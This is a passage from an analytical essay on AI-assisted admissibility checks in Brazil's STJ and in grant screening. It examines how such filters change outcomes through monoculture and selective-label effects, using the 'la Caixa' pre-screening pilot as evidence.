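A generous reader would say that Ana has answered the ground, because the STJ has no facts to re-examine if both sides accept them. A strict reader would say that she has only asserted that her question is legal, and that she needed to confront Súmula 7 and point to the passage where the state court set out the agreed facts. Both have read the agravo correctly but disagree about what "specifically" requires. Adding a sentence to the rule probably wouldn't settle that for the next case, which will have different facts and a different lawyer.

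Here too, the admissibility check comes close to judging the merits. To decide whether Ana has answered the ground, the reader has to decide whether adequate notice is a question of law or fact. Someone who already thinks that small print can never be notice will more readily see it as a question of law. Still, a strict reader could think that Ana is right about the bank and refuse her agravo anyway, so the two judgements remain separate in principle. As with the late benefits appeal, premise 1 can still hold even though the check isn't mechanical.

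Phrase-matching software would probably mark Ana's ground as unanswered, because her lawyer never wrote "Súmula 7". A modern language model should connect the two passages easily, but its answer might still depend on whether it was instructed to find grounds that the appellant did not "address", "contest" or "specifically refute". Whoever chooses that verb partly decides how strict the court will be, quite possibly without any justice having discussed the choice.

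The first step can go wrong too. Suppose the vice-president also remarked that the appeal was poorly organised. If the software lists this remark as a separate ground, Ana has failed to answer it and may lose for that reason, which can end the case. If the software instead misses a real ground, an agravo that should have stopped will go through. This mostly wastes the court's time, because a justice's staff can still catch the mistake.

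With this many agravos, even a small difference in strictness can affect many appellants. If, for illustration, software led the court to refuse 2% more of the 2025 agravos than staff would have, about 6,300 more appellants would have lost at this stage.

### Rules closer to the merits, and one that was purely formal

Other admissibility rules are even harder to separate from the merits. In one ruling that Migalhas reproduces, the STJ treats an appeal as inadmissible when the legal provisions it cites cannot support its argument. To apply that rule, the court has to interpret the provisions, which is close to rejecting the argument itself. Lemos's book on appeals to Brazil's top courts has a section on the "thin line" between admissibility and merits.

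The STJ is also about to apply a broader test. Rechmann (2026), in *Novo filtro exige que recursos ao STJ tenham relevância*, describes a law signed on 4 August that requires appellants to show that their case has economic, political, social or legal importance beyond the parties. The law presumes relevance for some cases, such as criminal prosecutions and claims worth more than 500 times the minimum wage. The court needs a two-thirds vote to reject a case as irrelevant and must give reasons.

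Legal scholars disagree about how much freedom this gives the justices. Hector Vieira told Rechmann that the justices will be applying a new admissibility requirement rather than choosing cases, because the presumptions, the vote and the duty to give reasons constrain them. Fábio Tavares Sobreira expects a much wider value judgement. Sobreira's view seems stronger where no presumption applies, since "relevant" can be read in so many ways. One presumption also directly involves the merits, because the law presumes relevance when the lower court contradicted the STJ's dominant case law. Applying it requires comparing the decision with that case law, which is often most of the work of deciding the appeal.

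By contrast, one STJ rule was so formal that software could have applied it almost perfectly. If a local holiday had extended the deadline, the appellant had to prove that the holiday existed, and the court refused appeals without that proof, even when they were filed on time. A 2024 law allowed appellants to correct the omission, and let courts ignore it if the information was already in the electronic file. According to BMA, the STJ applied the new law to appeals filed before it took effect. Premise 1 holds fully for the old rule, because the court could enforce it without considering the merits, yet the rule still ended good cases until the law changed.

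### The tools in use

The admissibility unit has used the Athos system since 2019, according to Oliveira and Pimenta. Athos tracks recurring legal issues and finds cases that raise an issue on which the STJ has issued, or will issue, a binding ruling. Ordinary text analysis can find cases that look alike, but deciding that they raise the same issue can take legal judgement. For example, Ana's lawyer might argue that a ruling about notices on a website doesn't cover small print on paper. A related tool, Socrates, works in the justices' chambers and indicates which parts of an appeal may be inadmissible, after users have validated its analysis.

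STJ Logos, a generative system that the court launched in February 2025, analyses documents and helps draft decisions. According to the STJ's *Relatório do Presidente* (2025), staff used it to draft an average of 8,700 documents, presumably per month, between February and June. The court also found that chambers using Logos for at least a quarter of their drafts issued about 30% more decisions. Some of that increase may be due to the temporary judges, eventually 300, whom the STJ was bringing in to help the chambers.

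Logos is used for more than admissibility. According to Curvello, more than half of the chambers' staff had been trained on it by July 2026. In November, Bonin (2026) reported in *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial* that the court would also train the justices to use it for case reports and draft decisions. A court that starts with software for sorting appeals can therefore later use AI to help write its rulings.

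The Supreme Federal Court, which handles constitutional questions, has also adopted AI tools. Its older system, Victor, matches appeals to issues that the court has already recognised as important enough to hear. In December 2024 it launched MARIA, a generative tool that summarises votes and drafts reports on appeals. Miranda describes filters at the court that produce standardised draft decisions, which then go through a chain of human review.

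The most detailed accuracy figures come from research outside the courts' own systems. Gonçalves (2026), in *Modelos de linguagem generativa e a prática decisória no STF*, reports the results of Victor Benigno Porto, a fellow researcher at the University of Brasília. Porto compared 15 AI-written decisions with those the Supreme Federal Court issued in appeals similar to the STJ's agravos. Only one AI-written decision fully matched the human conclusion. Twelve contained invented material, and 11 addressed the merits when they should have dealt only with whether the appeal could proceed. Three repeated the lower court's decision without examining it.

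The researchers used GPT-4o mini and o1, OpenAI models from 2024. Current models are far better and probably invent less material. They may still drift into the merits, because the boundary between admissibility and merits is difficult even for lawyers. The three drafts that repeated the lower court are the most worrying for someone like Ana, whose whole agravo is an argument that the lower court's refusal was wrong.

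### Resolution 615/2025

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees court administration, adopted national rules on AI in 2025, known as Resolution 615. They set guidelines for the development, use and governance of AI in the judiciary, according to the São Paulo state court (TJSP, 2025). Around that time, courts had at least 140 AI projects and 63 systems in use, according to the news site Itabira Online. The main uses were finding and grouping similar cases and classifying documents.

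The resolution treats conclusive judgements about how a legal rule applies to particular facts as high-risk uses of AI. It treats classifying cases and finding relevant precedents as low-risk. Drafting text for a judge, whether on preliminary questions or on the merits, is also low-risk, provided that the judge supervises the work and settles the final version.

Under the resolution, the first step of the AI analysis of Ana's agravo is fairly clearly low-risk, because the software only extracts the grounds of refusal. The second step is harder to place. A note to staff such as "ground 1: no reply found" looks like classification, but if the court treats it as settling the matter, the software has in effect applied Súmula 182 to the case. The risk level under the resolution therefore depends heavily on what the judge does with the output. The European Commission's draft guidelines are stricter,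 because later review by court staff does not change the risk level.

### What happens after a refusal

The STJ's admissibility unit kept more than 120,000 cases out of the justices' chambers between August 2024 and December 2025, which is roughly 90,000 a year, or about 4,000 per chamber over the whole period. The court's annual management report, *Relatório de Gestão do Exercício de 2025* (2026), describes the unit as a filter against clearly inadmissible appeals. According to the president's report, panels upheld 95.44% of the unit's refusals, and very few parties appealed against them.

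This is decent evidence that the unit isn't refusing appeals at random, but much weaker evidence about wrongful exclusions. The STJ doesn't state how many refusals the panels reviewed, and parties who gave up never reached a panel. If panels reviewed one refusal in ten, for example, 4.56% would mean about 550 reversals out of 120,000 refusals. The STJ also doesn't separate refusals that AI helped prepare from those that staff prepared alone, so the figure doesn't measure AI's accuracy.

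The panels don't necessarily reconsider a case from scratch, either. In August 2025 the STJ ruled that a panel rejecting an internal appeal may reproduce the reasons of the original decision if the party raises no relevant new argument. Under rules described by BMA, the president can also lead the review, in a virtual session, of appeals against the president's own decisions. If any other member objects to the president's vote, the case goes to a different justice. That safeguard works only if another member looks closely enough to object. Aquino (2025) found that 99.98% of virtual judgments by the STJ's private-law bodies in 2024 were unanimous. Easy cases may account for much of that, but reviews that are almost always unanimous can't reveal many errors.

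The most important question here is whether the STJ's use of these tools changes which appeals survive, and there appears to be no published study of it. A study would need to compare similar appeals handled with and without AI and follow them to a decision. The same gap exists for the filing software in India and Texas.

### What filters run by people have done

Admissibility checks done by people offer some indirect evidence. For much of its history, the European Court of Human Rights has rejected more than nine in ten of the applications it decided, without ruling on their merits. Many were hopeless, and others came too late or from people who hadn't first gone through their national courts. The high rejection rate shows how much depends on the admissibility stage, but not how many well-founded complaints the Court rejected there.

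A change to the Court's Rule 47 is more revealing because it mainly concerned paperwork. Since January 2014, applicants have had to complete every part of the official form and attach the required documents. An incomplete form generally doesn't stop the time limit from running. According to the Court's registry, about 12,000 of nearly 53,000 new applications (23%) failed to comply in the first year. Some applicants sent a corrected form in time. No judge examined the other applications, so nobody can tell how many contained good complaints.

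In *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), the US Supreme Court made the screening of lawsuits stricter by requiring plaintiffs to set out facts that make their claim plausible before they can use the courts to obtain the other side's documents. Jonah Gelbach argued in a 2012 *Yale Law Journal* article that counting how often judges dismiss cases can't measure the effect alone, because under a stricter standard defendants ask for dismissal more often and some people never sue. After allowing for these changes, he estimated that the new standard had left plaintiffs worse off in at least 15% to 21% of the cases in which defendants sought dismissal.

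Those cases were not necessarily good ones. Alexander Reinert, another legal scholar, found little correlation in older lawsuits between how detailed a complaint was and whether the plaintiff eventually won. If that holds more generally, filtering for detail is a poor way to find good claims. A plausibility test also requires far more judgment than a check for missing annexures, so the US estimates can't be applied to filing software. They are a better guide to what might happen if AI made the STJ's second step stricter.

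### The comparison with clerks

Defenders of AI in courts can reply that this filtering began long before the software arrived. Brazilian lawyers already used the term "defensive case law" for the strict admissibility rulings that Irber discusses in a dissertation on the STJ. People wrote Súmula 182, demanded proof of local holidays, and drafted Rule 47. If AI makes the same refusals faster, it has added little influence of its own.

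This reply is right about the baseline, and it is quite strong for simple filings. Before Florida standardised its reasons for rejection, clerks wrote thousands of their own. Software that checks case numbers consistently could well be fairer. If the Texas software makes fewer mistakes than clerks, switching it off would lead to more wrongful rejections, unless a much larger share of the software's mistakes are wrongful rejections.

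The reply is weaker for agravos, because there is no agreed set of correct answers. A developer could train software to match past staff decisions and report 95% agreement, but the software would also have copied how strict those decisions were. In the remaining 5% of cases, it could be mostly more generous or mostly stricter than staff, which matters more to appellants than the percentage.

A court could fairly easily test whether the software applies the admissibility rule as its staff do. It could give the same 1,000 agravos to two experienced staff members and to the software, without showing any of them the others' answers. If the software disagrees with the staff about as often as they disagree with each other, and doesn't consistently find more or fewer unanswered grounds than they do, those who defend limiting AI to admissibility checks have a good case. If it finds many more unanswered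 grounds than either person does, the court has changed its admissibility rule without meaning to.

Even if a single model matched human staff on average, it would apply much the same reading of the rules to everyone. With human staff, Ana's chances depend partly on who opens her file, which is unfair, but a strict reader affects only the files that person handles. The court could correct the model's reading for everyone at once, but it would first have to know that the reading was wrong.

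## How a filter changes decisions it does not make

If the STJ refuses Ana's agravo because it fails to answer a ground, nobody decides whether the bank treated her fairly. A defender of the restriction can accept this and still hold premise 2, that a check doesn't change which cases succeed on merit if it doesn't judge merit. Testing that premise requires counting outcomes.

A filter's influence is different from its harm, whether influence is measured against no filter or against the human check that the AI replaced. Software that replaced a clerk who kept losing letters from small universities would change many outcomes, mostly for the better. Software that applied Brazil's old rule on proving local holidays exactly as the staff did would have had no influence compared with them, but it would have done the same harm.

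An institution can measure influence directly with an experiment. In *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment on recruitment, the researchers randomly chose which applicants to invite to an AI interview before a recruiter reviewed them. The hiring manager who later interviewed the shortlisted candidates did not know which group each had been in. Any systematic difference between the two groups' final results therefore shows how much the AI stage changed outcomes compared with the process without it.

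### Fifty awards and a thousand applications

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and can make 50 awards. The rightful winners, in this example, are the 50 applicants its reviewers would rank highest if they read everything. An AI completeness check stops 100 applications, and its errors are unrelated to merit. Perhaps it misreads an unusual file format that strong and weak applicants use equally often.

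Each rightful winner has a one-in-ten chance of being among the 100, so the funder loses about five of them. It still has money for 50 awards, so five other applicants take their places, roughly from those the reviewers would have ranked 51st to 56th. The check therefore changes the result for about ten people, but nothing in the funder's annual report would look odd, because the number of awards is the same and the average quality of the winners hardly changes.

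The harm to research may be small, because the 53rd proposal is probably almost as good as the 48th, and a second panel might have preferred it. But the check is as likely to remove the best proposal as the 50th best. And the five people who lost their awards are no better off because somebody nearly as good received the money.

Premise 2 is therefore false as it stands. A check that ignores merit leaves the mix of strong and weak applications roughly as it was, which is presumably what its defenders have in mind, but it still changes who wins. Stopping the 100 weakest applications, on the other hand, would change nothing, since none of them would have won. To do that reliably, the filter would have to judge merit, which is exactly what the restriction forbids. (It could also work if incomplete forms came mostly from people with weak proposals. That is possible, but Reinert's finding that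 detailed complaints did no better in American courts is a reason not to assume it.)

The number of awards that change hands is roughly:

awards × share of rightful winners stopped × share of those not rescued

In the first example this is 50 × 0.1 × 1, or five. If reviewers look through the stopped applications and rescue a third of them, regardless of merit, the loss falls to about 3.3. Other versions of the filter give very different results:

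| What the filter does | Rightful winners stopped | Awards that change hands |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the weakest 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops 100 regardless of merit | 5 | 5 |
| Stops 100 regardless of merit, and reviewers rescue a third | 5 | 3.3 |
| Stops 100, hitting rightful winners at twice the average rate | 10 | 10 |
| Stops 500 regardless of merit | 25 | 25 |
| Stops 950 regardless of merit | 47.5 | 47.5 |

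In the last row, the reviewers receive 50 applications and have 50 awards to make. If they have to spend all the money, the filter has determined who gets every award, even though people sign the award letters.

A filter's influence depends on how many cases it stops, how its errors relate to merit, and how many of the stopped cases people rescue. The relation between errors and merit is the hardest to guess. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a bias at the earliest stage of hiring that depends on which AI tools applicants and employers use and can lock in a dominant style of résumé. If a filter favours a style that strong applicants tend to avoid, it will stop more rightful winners than its overall exclusion rate suggests.

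All these figures compare the AI with having no filter. Suppose a clerk used to stop 100 applications, also regardless of merit. If the AI stops the same 100, it has no influence compared with the clerk. If it stops 90 of them and ten others, it changes about 0.6 awards per round. If it stops a completely different random selection, about five applicants who would have won under the clerk lose, although the AI makes no more mistakes than the clerk did. Two checks can have the same error rate and produce different winners, so accuracy alone doesn't measure the AI's influence.

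### Choosing from somebody else's list

Political scientists have studied a similar kind of influence since the 1960s. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) examined a dispute over whether a few people held power in local communities, as sociologists kept finding, or whether it was widely spread, as political scientists kept finding. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) argued that many researchers had looked only at situations where somebody made a decision. They had missed "nondecision-making", which means limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating values, institutions and procedures.

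Someone who studied a grants committee only by attending its meetings would make the same mistake. The members might argue openly and vote fairly on 900 proposals, but the observer would learn nothing about the 100 that a filter had already removed.

People may also change their behaviour before any decision. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept. Congress may pass all of them, but that doesn't show the president has power over Congress. In the same way, a filter that stops almost nobody could have a large influence if people who expect to fail don't apply. The formula above leaves these people out, but a full comparison between having a filter and having none would have to include them.

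Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of a nondecision fails to separate covert control from a more general bias in how a community works. For an admissibility check, that distinction matters a great deal when assigning blame, but it doesn't change how many awards are affected. Five awards go to different recipients whether an official planned it or the software misread some scans.

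*On the rule of k names* (Barberà and Coelho, 2004) analyzes how much control comes from making a shortlist. Under this rule, a committee lists k candidates and somebody else must choose one of them. For example, Brazil's president has appointed the heads of federal universities from lists of three. The committee decides the outcome if the list has only one name, but has no influence if the list includes every candidate.

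The cases in between are more interesting. Suppose a list-maker prefers candidate A, then B, C and D, while the chooser prefers C, then B, A and D. With a list of two, the list-maker offers A and D, and the chooser takes A. With a list of three, the list-maker has to include B or C, so it offers A, B and D, and the chooser takes B. Only with all four names does the chooser get C. Nobody wants D, but D is useful for filling up the list. (If the chooser can make credible threats, such as promising to pick D out of spite, the results are somewhat better for the chooser.)

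One American version is closer to an admissibility check, because the list comes from test scores rather than a vote. Barberà and Coelho describe a civil service rule under which examiners score job applicants and a manager must hire one of the top three available. The examiners are supposed to be neutral, but their scores still prevent the manager from hiring the applicant in fourth place.

A list-maker gains more control when rejecting the whole list would leave the choosers worse off. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses local referendums in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. Suppose the median voter wants to spend $10 million on schools and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is $6 million,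 this voter will accept up to $14 million. If the fallback is zero, officials who want the largest budget can get up to $20 million.

A grants committee may be in a similar position if it loses any money it doesn't spend this year. It will probably fund a mediocre list of applications rather than return the money. A bad filter has less influence if the committee can reopen the call or ask to see the applications the filter stopped.

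Choosers can also protect themselves by thinking ahead. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, a 1987 article, agenda setters in earlier theory had nearly dictatorial influence over sincere voters but much less over strategic ones. The article argues that the more varied agendas of real legislatures give setters more influence even over strategic voters. Reviewers can compensate for a filter only if they have some idea of what it removed, and often they won't.

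Where an institution puts the software also affects how much of the list people control. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, assessed an AI recruitment tool before a municipality integrated it, and compared three ways of using it. In the first, the AI checks only mandatory requirements and people assess everyone who passes. In the second, the AI also interviews and scores candidates, and staff discuss its ranking instead of their own scores. In the third, only the top-ranked candidates go forward, and human judgment "cannot reach or reconsider" the others.

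The tool is the same in all three versions, but its influence over who gets the job could be very different. The first version, which is close to restricting the tool to admissibility checks, leaves people the most to decide. Even so, they assess only the candidates who pass the mandatory requirements. If the software wrongly finds that someone lacks a required licence, people won't assess that candidate, just as they won't assess one who falls below the cut-off in the third version.

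This influence is limited because a filter can block a case but cannot by itself make a chosen case win. Suppose a corrupt official wants to use the filter to get an award for the applicant reviewers would rank 80th. The filter would have to reject at least 30 of the 79 applicants ranked higher. A check that stops 10% of applications regardless of merit would remove only about eight of them.

An official who knew the likely ranking could do it by stopping just those 30 applications (3% of the total), so a low exclusion rate doesn't prove that a filter has little influence. But the official would have to predict the reviewers' judgments, and checking deadlines and forms doesn't do that. If the reviewers also have a minimum standard and the favoured proposal falls below it, removing its rivals won't help.

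### When one group passes less often

A check can shift awards from one group to another even if the reviewers treat both groups equally. Suppose 90% of applicants from large universities and 80% from small ones pass the check, and the reviewers fund 10% of the admitted applicants from each group. Then 9% of all applicants from large universities receive funding, compared with 8% from small ones.

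An audit of the reviewers would find nothing wrong, because they funded the same share of admitted applicants from each group. To close the gap, they would have to fund 11.25% of the admitted applicants from small universities, which the large universities might well call favouritism. Because the check ignores merit, there is no reason to expect that the stricter filtering removed mainly weak applications from small universities, which would have left a stronger pool and could have narrowed the gap without reviewers favouring them.

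In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Kitchen and colleagues (2017) give the general rule, building on a standard called equal opportunity, under which qualified people from each group should have the same chance of success. A person's overall chance is the chance of passing the first stage multiplied by the chance of succeeding after that. If qualified members of one group are 1 + ε times as likely to pass the first stage, and those who pass are 1 + δ times as likely to succeed at the second, they are (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times as likely to succeed overall. In the university example this is 1.125 × 1, if the two groups' rates also hold for their qualified members. Equal treatment at the second stage therefore leaves the first stage's gap unchanged.

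They illustrate this with a company that interviews 20 of 100 applicants and hires two. Ninety applicants belong to a majority group and ten to a minority, with the same proportion qualified in each. If the company treats both groups equally at both stages, it hires 0.2 people from the minority on average. If it triples the minority's relative chance at either stage, the average rises to 0.5. If the first stage cuts the minority's relative chance to a third, the second stage has to triple it to get back to 0.2.

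A later stage can't always make this correction. In the same example, the harsh first stage interviews 0.71 minority candidates on average, so in many rounds there would be none for the company to hire. Bower and colleagues conclude that getting the first stage right is important.

Their rule also assumes that the first stage is fair to people who are qualified for the *final* decision, not just to people who meet its own requirements. An admissibility check can easily break this assumption. Their example is a candidate who has the skills for a job but a poor résumé because nobody explained how to write one. Similarly, suppose 5% of fundable applicants from large universities submit an incomplete form, compared with 20% from small universities that have no grants office. A completeness check that never makes a mistake would still admit 95% of the first group and 80% of the second, so improving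 the software's accuracy can't fix the problem.

The first stage also usually has the least information. In the model used in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (2019), only some of each candidate's features are available at the first stage, and more become available at each later stage. Similarly, a funder may have no information showing that an incomplete application is excellent until a reviewer has read it.

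### One applicant and five funders

An applicant who fails one funder's check can usually try another. This is a reasonable reply to much of the above, but it is weaker if the funders make the same mistakes.

Suppose a good applicant applies to five funders, each of which wrongly excludes 10% of good applicants. If the funders' errors are independent, the chance that all five exclude this person is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model and it makes the same error each time, the chance is 1 in 10. In both cases, good applicants average 0.5 wrongful exclusions across the five applications, and each funder that audits its own check finds a 10% error rate. The funders would have to compare their records to notice the difference.

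Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person. They measure the problem by dividing the actual rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if errors were independent. A result of one means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance. For the five funders using the same model, the result is 10,000.

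*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) uses two groups of employers to illustrate the same problem. Employers in both groups wrongly reject candidates 20% of the time, but only in one group are some candidates rejected by every employer and left without a job. In the paper's audit of commercial image, speech and text systems, different systems failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

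*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that sharing software is common, partly because few institutions can afford to build their own. By 2021, 700 companies relied on the hiring vendor HireVue, according to Bommasani and colleagues. A vendor may adapt its system for each client, so these companies don't necessarily make identical decisions. In experiments, the same researchers found that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often, while the effect of sharing a large general-purpose model depended on how developers adapted it.

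Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

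The researchers also had 20 language models rate résumés, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a mix of the models, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so the 20% figure does not measure wrongful exclusion.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten more recent open models, each before and after the additional training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The models repeatedly chose between two invented candidates for a job. The additional training raised the share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models usually passed over from 5.6% to 17.3%. (If each model had preferred either candidate with equal probability, independently of the others, the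 share would be about 1%.)

Much of that increase seems to benefit employers, because the trained models gave more weight to skills and experience and so agreed more on which candidates were better. But the models also became less favourable to older applicants. Models shut out 20.1% of candidates over 40 in this way, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Across combinations of age, race and gender, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

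These experiments tested judgments of how well someone fits a job, so they are only indirect evidence about admissibility checks. Errors in a completeness check might overlap less, because funders ask for different documents, or more, if a model can't read a particular kind of scan that an applicant sends to every funder.

Shared models may also help applicants. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) finds, in a theoretical model, that more applicants get their first choice when employers all use one algorithm. Popular applicants receive many offers but can accept only one, so the employers they turn down move on to other people. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated job market, where sharing a model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when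 firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

This argument is weaker for admissibility checks. An employer whose first choice goes elsewhere can move down its ranking, but an application that failed the check was never ranked. The total number of awards may be the same, and the admitted applicants may have more to choose from, but the same people are still excluded.

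Institutions can be worse off too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate for each member alone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against a quick analogy with crops that all catch the same disease, but finds more force in the objection that a single algorithm gives society less information. For example, if one of the five funders admits an applicant whom the other four stopped, and the project succeeds, all five can learn from it. If they all use the same model and it wrongly stops that applicant, none of them finds out that the project would have succeeded.

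### The missing outcomes

Even a funder working alone has this problem. It can follow the 50 projects it funds, but it doesn't see what would have happened to the 100 applications its check stopped. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. A label is the outcome a model should predict, and an earlier decision determines which cases have one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long known a version of it, verification bias, which can arise when doctors select only some patients for the test that would confirm a diagnosis.

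Bail decisions are a standard example. A judge can find out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the defendant is released. A judge who detains too many harmless people will therefore see few of those mistakes. The STJ's figure for upheld refusals has a similar weakness, because it covers only refusals that somebody challenged.

From its records alone, the funder with 1,000 applications can't rule out that the check excluded none of the 50 rightful winners, or that it excluded all of them. The estimate of five depends on the assumption that errors were unrelated to merit, and the funder has no outcomes that would test it. Good results from the 50 funded projects are only weak evidence, because the funder would probably see good results however many rightful winners the check excluded.

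Retraining the software on these records can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which a model accepts only one kind of applicant, and everyone it accepts succeeds. Retraining on those successes pushes the model's parameter to its maximum, because the data contain no information about anyone else. The problem can recur at every stage of a longer process. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) explains that the institution has full information only on people who reached the last stage.

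Statistical corrections exist, but they need assumptions that an admissibility rule tends to violate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only partial answers where a decision-maker knew things that the records don't contain. Its precise estimates require that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. They also require that every kind of case had some chance of getting through. A funder that rejects every late application violates this second assumption, because there are no admitted late applications to compare with the rejected ones.

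De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for missing outcomes often fail even when the records contain everything relevant. They suggest filling in some of those outcomes with experts' judgments where the experts consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a method of this kind in simulations of selective labels, the problem that arises when, for example, child-maltreatment hotline workers learn the outcomes only of reports they pursue. The method performed best in every case except the one designed to make it fail. For an admissibility check, though, agreement may be poor evidence of a proposal's merit, because clerks might always reject a certain file format, whatever the proposals contain.

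Differences between the people doing the checking can be more useful, and *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes an evaluation method that relies on them. Suppose a funder with a fixed quality standard randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two clerks. The lenient clerk stops 50, and 50 of the remaining 950 win awards. The strict clerk stops 150, and 45 of the remaining 850 win. The extra 100 applications the strict clerk stopped probably included about five that would have won, although the funder would need larger numbers to rule out chance.

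This comparison is possible only because the clerks differ. If the funder replaces both with one model that applies the same standard to every file, it gets the consistency it wanted but can no longer make the comparison. It would then have to set one up, for instance by sending a few failed applications to the reviewers anyway.

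## Grant pre-screening: how many good proposals are lost

In 2022 the "la Caixa" Foundation ran its AI pre-screening of biomedical proposals alongside the normal selection process. Every proposal that the AI would have removed still went to peer review, so the Foundation could later see which of them won funding.

The training test showed that the system predicts merit, but the Foundation's staff describe it in terms of admissibility. In *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*, Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz call the step "content eligibility", although its purpose is to find immature proposals. The pilot is still unusually useful evidence, because few funders have published any outcomes for the proposals their filters would stop.

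### The "la Caixa" pilot

The programme funds health research in Spain and Portugal, with grants of up to €1 million. It receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds between one in 20 and one in 15. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, describe a process that works like this:

1. Staff check that the application meets the formal eligibility rules.
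2. Three language models, trained on the full texts and peer-review scores of earlier proposals, each place the new proposal in a bottom, middle or top class. They get no personal information about the applicants.
3. If all three models choose the bottom class, the proposal goes to two human reviewers who have served on the programme's selection committees. If even one model chooses a higher class, the proposal goes straight to peer review.
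4. If either reviewer has a reasonable doubt about removing the proposal, it goes to peer review too. Otherwise it is out.
5. About 200 outside experts score the remaining proposals, and around 80 applicants go on to interviews.

In the 2022 trial, the models unanimously flagged 116 of 546 proposals, and the reviewers rescued 30. The published account is inconsistent about where those 30 came from. A flow chart shows all of them coming from the 116, which leaves 460 proposals for peer review (546 − 116 + 30). The main text describes a wider set of 229 proposals, of which 216 had been flagged by at least one model and 13 by none. It reports 30 rescues but doesn't specify which part of this set they came from.

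The flow chart is probably right. Its total of 460 works only if all 30 rescued proposals came from the 116 that were flagged, and under the unanimity rule the other proposals didn't need rescuing. If so, the reviewers put back 26% of the flagged proposals, and the filter would have removed the remaining 86.

None of the 30 rescued proposals even reached the interviews. But the reviewers agreed to discard two proposals that went on to win grants in the real competition. The models had flagged only one of these. The other was among the 13 unflagged proposals, which in normal operation would have gone straight to peer review, so the filter would have lost one winner, not two. (It isn't quite certain that all three models flagged that winner, but Carbonell Cortés and colleagues later describe it as discarded by the algorithm, which suggests that they did.)

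The Foundation has used the filter in actual screening since 2023. The 2025 figures come from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a page of extracts from an article in *Nature*.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged for removal | Rescued | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

### The share of awards lost

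The programme's success rates imply between 27 and 37 awards in 2022, so one lost award is a loss rate of roughly 3%. That estimate is very uncertain, because one loss in about 30 awards is consistent with a true loss rate anywhere from almost zero to about one in six.

If later rounds also lost one winner for every 86 proposals removed, the filter removed the equivalent of 0.7 winners in 2023 and 0.9 in 2025, or between 2% and 3% of the awards each year. Nobody can check this, because the removed proposals never reached peer review.

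By comparison, removing 86 proposals at random in 2022 would have eliminated about five winners. The models did much better than chance because they had learned what reviewers tend to score badly. A completeness check doesn't use that information, so a funder can't cite the 3% as evidence that its own check for missing forms is harmless.

Reviewers rescued 65 flagged proposals in 2022 and 2023, the two rounds with known results. One reached the interviews and none won a grant, whereas 65 typical proposals would have produced about four winners. The models were mostly right about the proposals that reviewers rescued, and reviewers did not rescue the one winner that the models wrongly flagged. A rescue rate of 26% or 36% is therefore poor evidence for premise 3, that people can correct the check's errors afterwards.

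Ines Bouzon Arnaiz of the Foundation told *Nature* that it was removing proposals with "no chance of being finally selected". That is slightly too strong, given the 2022 winner. It's also unclear how much work the filter saves. According to Sandström and Thelwall's *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), a full review takes three detailed expert reports, so removing 76 proposals in 2025 would have saved 228 reports. But checking the 122 flagged proposals took 244 quick readings.

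Many of the human reviewers in the 2022 trial doubted that this was worth it, and some suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the initial screening. The Foundation replied that a quick reading takes far less effort than a report. It also rejected a lottery at that stage because about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature.

### Why unusual proposals are at risk

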